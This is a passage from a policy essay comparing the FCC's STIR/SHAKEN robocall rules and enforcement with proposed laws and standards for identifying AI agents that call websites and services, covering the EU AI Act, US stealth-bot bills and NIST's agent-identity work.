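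Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019 to stop illegal *robocalls*, automated calls that often display somebody else's number. The Act directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require telephone companies to adopt a signing standard called STIR/SHAKEN by 30 June 2021. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) describes how the agency has since extended parts of the rules to nearly every company that carries a call.

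### How a telephone company signs a call

Suppose the booking agent rings the restaurant instead of using its website. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), signing works like this:

1. The booking company's telephone provider creates a short record containing the provider's name, the caller's number and an *attestation*, a letter that shows how much the provider knows about the caller.
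2. The provider signs the record and sends it with the call, along with the address of the public key.
3. The restaurant's provider checks the signature. It can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

| Attestation | What the provider claims | When the booking agent might get it |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number | The provider also supplied the number |
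| B (partial) | It knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to use the number | The company got its number elsewhere |
| C (gateway) | It can't make either claim | The call came from abroad |

Even an A only means that the number is genuine and the provider knows its customer. If the agent phoned in forty false bookings from the company's own number, all forty calls could correctly carry an A.

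A provider also needs permission to sign calls, and an industry body, the Governance Authority, sets the conditions. An administrator gives each approved provider a token, which the provider exchanges for a certificate at one of 11 certification authorities. Certificates expire, so a provider that loses its token eventually can no longer sign. Web Bot Auth has no equivalent permission system, because anyone with a domain can publish a key.

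### Tracing a call and cutting off a provider

Investigators can trace a call by asking the recipient's provider which company passed it on, then asking that company the same question, and so on back to the source. If the call is signed, they can go straight to the provider that signed it. An industry group runs these traces under FCC oversight, and FCC rules give each provider 24 hours to answer. The restaurant has no such right to an answer from a cloud company whose address appears in its web log.

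The FCC can cut off a provider by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Each provider files details of its business and its plan for preventing illegal calls, and other providers may accept calls directly only from those listed. The database had more than 11,000 filings in July 2026.

In December 2024, the FCC ordered 2,411 providers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay in the database. It removed 185 of them on 6 August 2025 and more than 1,200 later that month. Removed providers need approval from two FCC bureaus to return. On 2 September 2026, the FCC (2026) removed another 14 and gave all other US providers two days to start blocking their traffic.

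These removals show that the FCC can cut off a company quickly, but they are weaker evidence that it finds the worst offenders. The 14 companies had failed to correct their filings, which is much easier to prove than knowingly carrying fraudulent calls.

The FCC also imposes fines. In the agency's best-known case over signing, Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestations to 3,978 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and displayed a false number. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, and the FCC separately fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

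### Results after five years

In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus had seen (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). The share was 38.0% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). TransNexus sells call-authentication software and gets its data from hundreds of providers that use it, so the figures may not represent the whole network. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* attributes part of the problem to weaknesses in how smaller carriers sign calls.

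TransNexus classed 3.2% of calls in August as robocalls. If that figure includes unsigned calls, its data imply roughly the following for every million calls:

| Attestation | Calls | Robocalls | Robocalls as a share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 338,000 | 5,400 | 1.6% |
| B | 57,000 | 2,200 | 3.8% |
| C | 80,000 | 6,200 | 7.8% |
| None, or signed with no level reported | 525,000 | 18,200 | 3.5% |

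At least 43% of robocalls therefore arrived signed. The true share may be nearer half, because the last row includes about 73,000 signed calls.

The attestations are somewhat informative, since a C-level call was nearly five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call. But calls in the last row were only slightly more likely than average to be robocalls. If the restaurant's provider refused every call without an A, it would block 26,600 robocalls and about 635,000 other calls. After five years of mandatory signing, a provider still can't reasonably refuse calls just because they lack a good signature.

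In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* reports a significant decrease in complaints to the FCC, with 906,622 from 2020 to 2024. Signing calls may have helped, but the FCC was also tightening its rules on blocking and tracing calls, so the decrease doesn't show how much signing contributed.

### Why illegal calls continue

Some providers vouch for callers they shouldn't. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carried an A-level attestation. TransNexus' figures imply that about 17% of robocalls did. The two companies were counting different things, since many robocalls are legal. TransNexus also found that the ten providers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

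The FCC mainly blames unclear standards. For example, a business may get its number from one provider and make calls through another, and the second provider can't easily confirm that the business has the right to use it. Lingo gave its A-level attestations because the customer said it had that right. Unclear standards probably explain many honest mistakes, but they don't explain why providers with so many robocalls choose the highest level so often. Numeracle points out that originating carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Numeracle has a commercial interest in saying so, but this incentive explains the worst offenders better than unclear standards do.

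A correct attestation may not help much either, because a fraudster can rent a number and call from it without spoofing. The FCC (2025) acknowledges that call authentication often does not reveal "who is calling".

A call also loses its signature if it crosses an older network, because STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, TransNexus suspected that some providers were routing calls through older networks to hide that they had signed them.

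Penalties within the signing system have been light. The Governance Authority has permanently revoked some tokens after FCC enforcement, but on its own initiative it has done so only for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. As far as the FCC knows, the Authority has never suspended or removed a certification authority.

Other providers could refuse calls from the worst offenders without waiting for the FCC. ZipDX, a telephone company that monitors robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. The National Consumer Law Center describes a provider, SK Teleco, whose business partners kept accepting its calls after repeated traces had identified it as a source of scams. The partners knew this and could have blocked the calls, but they earned money by carrying them. Similarly, a bulk email company that knows its customer is a fraudulent AI agent could refuse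 to send the agent's emails, but would lose revenue by doing so.

In May 2026, the FCC proposed stricter rules that would require each provider to verify the companies that send it calls, monitor their traffic and cut them off if they are a likely source of illegal calls. Providers would also have to refuse unsigned calls that arrive over internet-based networks.

### Telephone networks and the open web

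| | Telephone calls | Agents' web requests |
|---|---|---|
| What the signing rule covers | Calls by people and machines alike | No rule; some operators sign voluntarily |
| Who signs | A provider that vouches for its customer | Usually the agent's operator |
| Who can sign | Approved providers | Anyone who can publish a key |
| Who checks | The recipient's provider | The website or its CDN |
| Traffic from abroad | Enters through a US provider | Can reach the website directly |

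The telephone rules require providers to sign calls by people as well as machines, so they avoid the hardest problem in identifying agents, which is detecting whether a caller is human. A comparable rule for the web would cover every browser and so affect everyone who browses the web. Anonymous credentials would make such a rule less intrusive, but they would also remove the tracing that the telephone rules provide.

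The FCC also has far fewer companies to supervise than a web regulator would. The United States had 471 million retail telephone connections in June 2024, but the database listed only 10,872 providers in April 2026. Providers supply numbers, carry calls and send bills, so they normally have some record of each customer. Web hosting companies also keep customer records, but an agent can run on a home computer, and its operator can register a new domain in minutes.

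Telephone calls and agent requests also differ when they come from abroad. The first US provider to receive a foreign call has legal duties of its own, so the FCC can penalise a US company even if it can't penalise the caller. But a foreign agent can send a request to a restaurant's web server without any US company vouching for it. A CDN in front of the website could take on the provider's role, but many websites don't use one.

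Tool platforms and payment networks resemble the telephone network more closely than open websites do. They already reject callers without credentials, and card networks impose duties on banks and merchants by contract. A legislature could model rules for these platforms and networks on the telephone rules without requiring every browser to sign its requests.

### Laws on telling people that they are dealing with AI

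Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which Otsuka and colleagues list as taking effect in August 2026, covers AI systems that interact directly with "natural persons" (human beings). Developers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If the booking agent calls the restaurant and a waiter answers, the waiter should learn that the caller is an AI. This duty doesn't apply if the agent fills in the restaurant's web form and only software reads it.

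Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A website might be able to detect such a mark in a long review posted by an agent, but a name and telephone number in a booking form leave little room for one. The mark also doesn't have to identify the agent's operator.

California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law counts companies as persons, so using an agent to deceive a business in this way during a sale might break it. But the law doesn't require an ordinary booking agent to identify itself to a website, and it expressly imposes no duty on companies that provide services to online platforms, such as web hosts.

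### Bills that would make agents identify themselves

The proposed federal Stealth Bot Prohibition Act comes closer to what a restaurant would need. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a stealth bot as one that interacts with a website "without prior disclosure of its identity and purpose". Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, explains that the definition of a bot includes AI agents. The bill contains two prohibitions:

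- deploying a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden a website's technical or commercial operation
- intentionally disguising a bot as a human user, in connection with a generative AI model or service

Forty false bookings by an undeclared agent would probably break the first rule, because the empty tables burden the restaurant's business, but one genuine booking probably wouldn't. The second rule is harder to apply, because a court would have to decide whether an operator who leaves Chrome's usual User-Agent string unchanged is intentionally disguising the agent.

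Three members of the House introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it was in committee as of 23 September. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján have since introduced a Senate version with support from 131 organisations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the House bill through civil penalties. The duty would fall on whoever deploys or directs the bot, and the restaurant could still admit anyone.

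New York's legislature passed a narrower bill, the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, on 5 June 2026. The governor had not yet signed it by 13 October, according to ZwillGen. The bill would cover automated visits to news websites, including those by AI agents. The operator would have to name its software and company in an accurate User-Agent string and disclose how it will use the content. Violations that harm the news site could cost the operator up to $15,000 a day.

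A User-Agent string is a weak basis for such a duty because it is easy to copy, and the New York bill would work better if it required a signature. However, the bill would help with tracing by letting a news publisher, without first filing a lawsuit, obtain a subpoena that makes an internet provider or other service identify a suspected violator.

Writing for EFF, Daly and Noble (2026) accept in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots* that some bots overload websites, but argue that the federal bill misses the harmful ones and hurts everyone else. The bill's first rule addresses part of this objection, because it requires likely harm as well as a lack of disclosure. The rule against posing as a human doesn't require likely harm, so a journalist who used an AI agent to check whether a shop charges people different prices could break it without harming the shop's website.

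Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted AI agents in a draft called the AI AGENT Act (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026)). The bill's full title includes "Access" and "Nondiscriminatory Transfer", which suggests it is partly about getting services to admit agents. A registry could still help those services find an agent's operator.

### No general duty on the services that agents call

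No law in force in the United States, the European Union or China appears to require websites or tool servers in general to demand an agent's identity. The American bills above wouldn't require this either, because they regulate the caller.

Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the rules in five jurisdictions in April 2026 and found no US federal law on AI identity. China requires metadata that links AI-generated content to the system that produced it. It also keeps an official record of each registered public-facing AI service. That record could help the authorities trace a Chinese operator, but a website doesn't have to check it before admitting an agent. Japan's AI law imposes no binding obligations.

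October 2025 guidance from Singapore's cybersecurity agency comes closer to a duty to authenticate agents. It tells organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and authenticate them with short-lived credentials. This is good practice for a company that controls its agents or knows its partners, but the guidance doesn't legally require a restaurant to turn away unknown agents.

Banking has narrower duties that can cover agents. EU payment rules require a company that reads customers' bank accounts or starts payments through a bank's interface to identify itself to the bank with a certificate. The certificate includes the company's authorisation number and the name of the regulator that authorised it. These rules apply whether or not the company's software is an AI agent. They work because the company needs a regulator's approval before it can offer the service. Running a booking agent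 requires no such approval.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance, which are usually voluntary for private companies. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asks what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last or change with each task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

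The questions are about agents inside an organisation, which can require each agent to have an account. The answers may therefore help a calendar company more than a restaurant.

NIST received over 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), from the programme for a conference session on 10 November, describes a planned project to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls the project "potential". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the page now uses.) NIST has released a summary of the comments and is still taking feedback, so there is no finished standard yet for companies to follow or for a legislature to make mandatory.

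### What a duty on services would have to specify

A law would have to specify which services it covers. Payment interfaces and bulk messaging services are better places to start than restaurant websites, because they can demand credentials from every program and the harm often falls on outsiders. A law that required credentials from every program could also avoid defining an AI agent, which is useful because definitions of automated software can easily be too broad. The federal bill's definition of "bot", for example, includes any software that "otherwise accesses" a website. Read literally, that would include an ordinary browser.

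The law would also have to specify what information an operator must provide and who checks it. The FCC's proposed checks on telephone providers offer a starting point:

| Information | What it would add for agents |
|---|---|
| Legal name, with supporting records | More than the product name and domain a website may get now |
| A real business address, excluding virtual offices and post office boxes | Somewhere to deliver a legal notice |
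| Owners with at least a 10% stake | A way to notice when a banned operator returns with a new company |
| Past investigations, and refusals by other providers | A warning before the service admits the operator |

The four-person booking company could supply all of this in an afternoon. A hobbyist has no company to register and may not want to give strangers a home address, so a trusted intermediary would need to hold the address. The law should also distinguish an operator's identity from a user's permission, because a real company's agent may do something its user never requested.

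An organization that vouches for operators needs a reason to refuse a paying customer. The law could make it liable for part of the damage when it fails to carry out the required checks, and an independent authority could suspend it after repeated failures. The FCC has asked whether ten business days is a reasonable time to review evidence against a provider, but an agent sending two requests a second would make about 2.4 million requests in those two weeks. In serious cases, the authority would therefore need the power to suspend the organization first and hear its appeal soon afterwards.

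Services would need clear rules for handling callers without an identifier. A messaging service might let them send ten messages a day but refuse ten thousand, while a bank might refuse every transfer. If each service could choose for itself, those that profit from bad agents would keep admitting them, as SK Teleco's partners did.

The law would have to say how long services keep their records and who can see them. OpenAI took about 12 weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, so a 30-day log would have been useless, though six months would have been enough. The law could give operators 24 hours to answer an authorised investigator, as with telephone calls. It shouldn't let a service demand the name of an agent's user merely because the service objects to the agent.

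Finally, the law would need a rule for foreign operators. It could require them to have a domestic sponsor that vouches for them and accepts legal responsibility, much as a US provider has duties when it brings in a foreign call. Covered services would refuse foreign agents without a sponsor. This would give a regulator a domestic company to penalise, but it would shut out honest foreign operators too small to find a sponsor, and a fraudster could still send messages through a service in another country.
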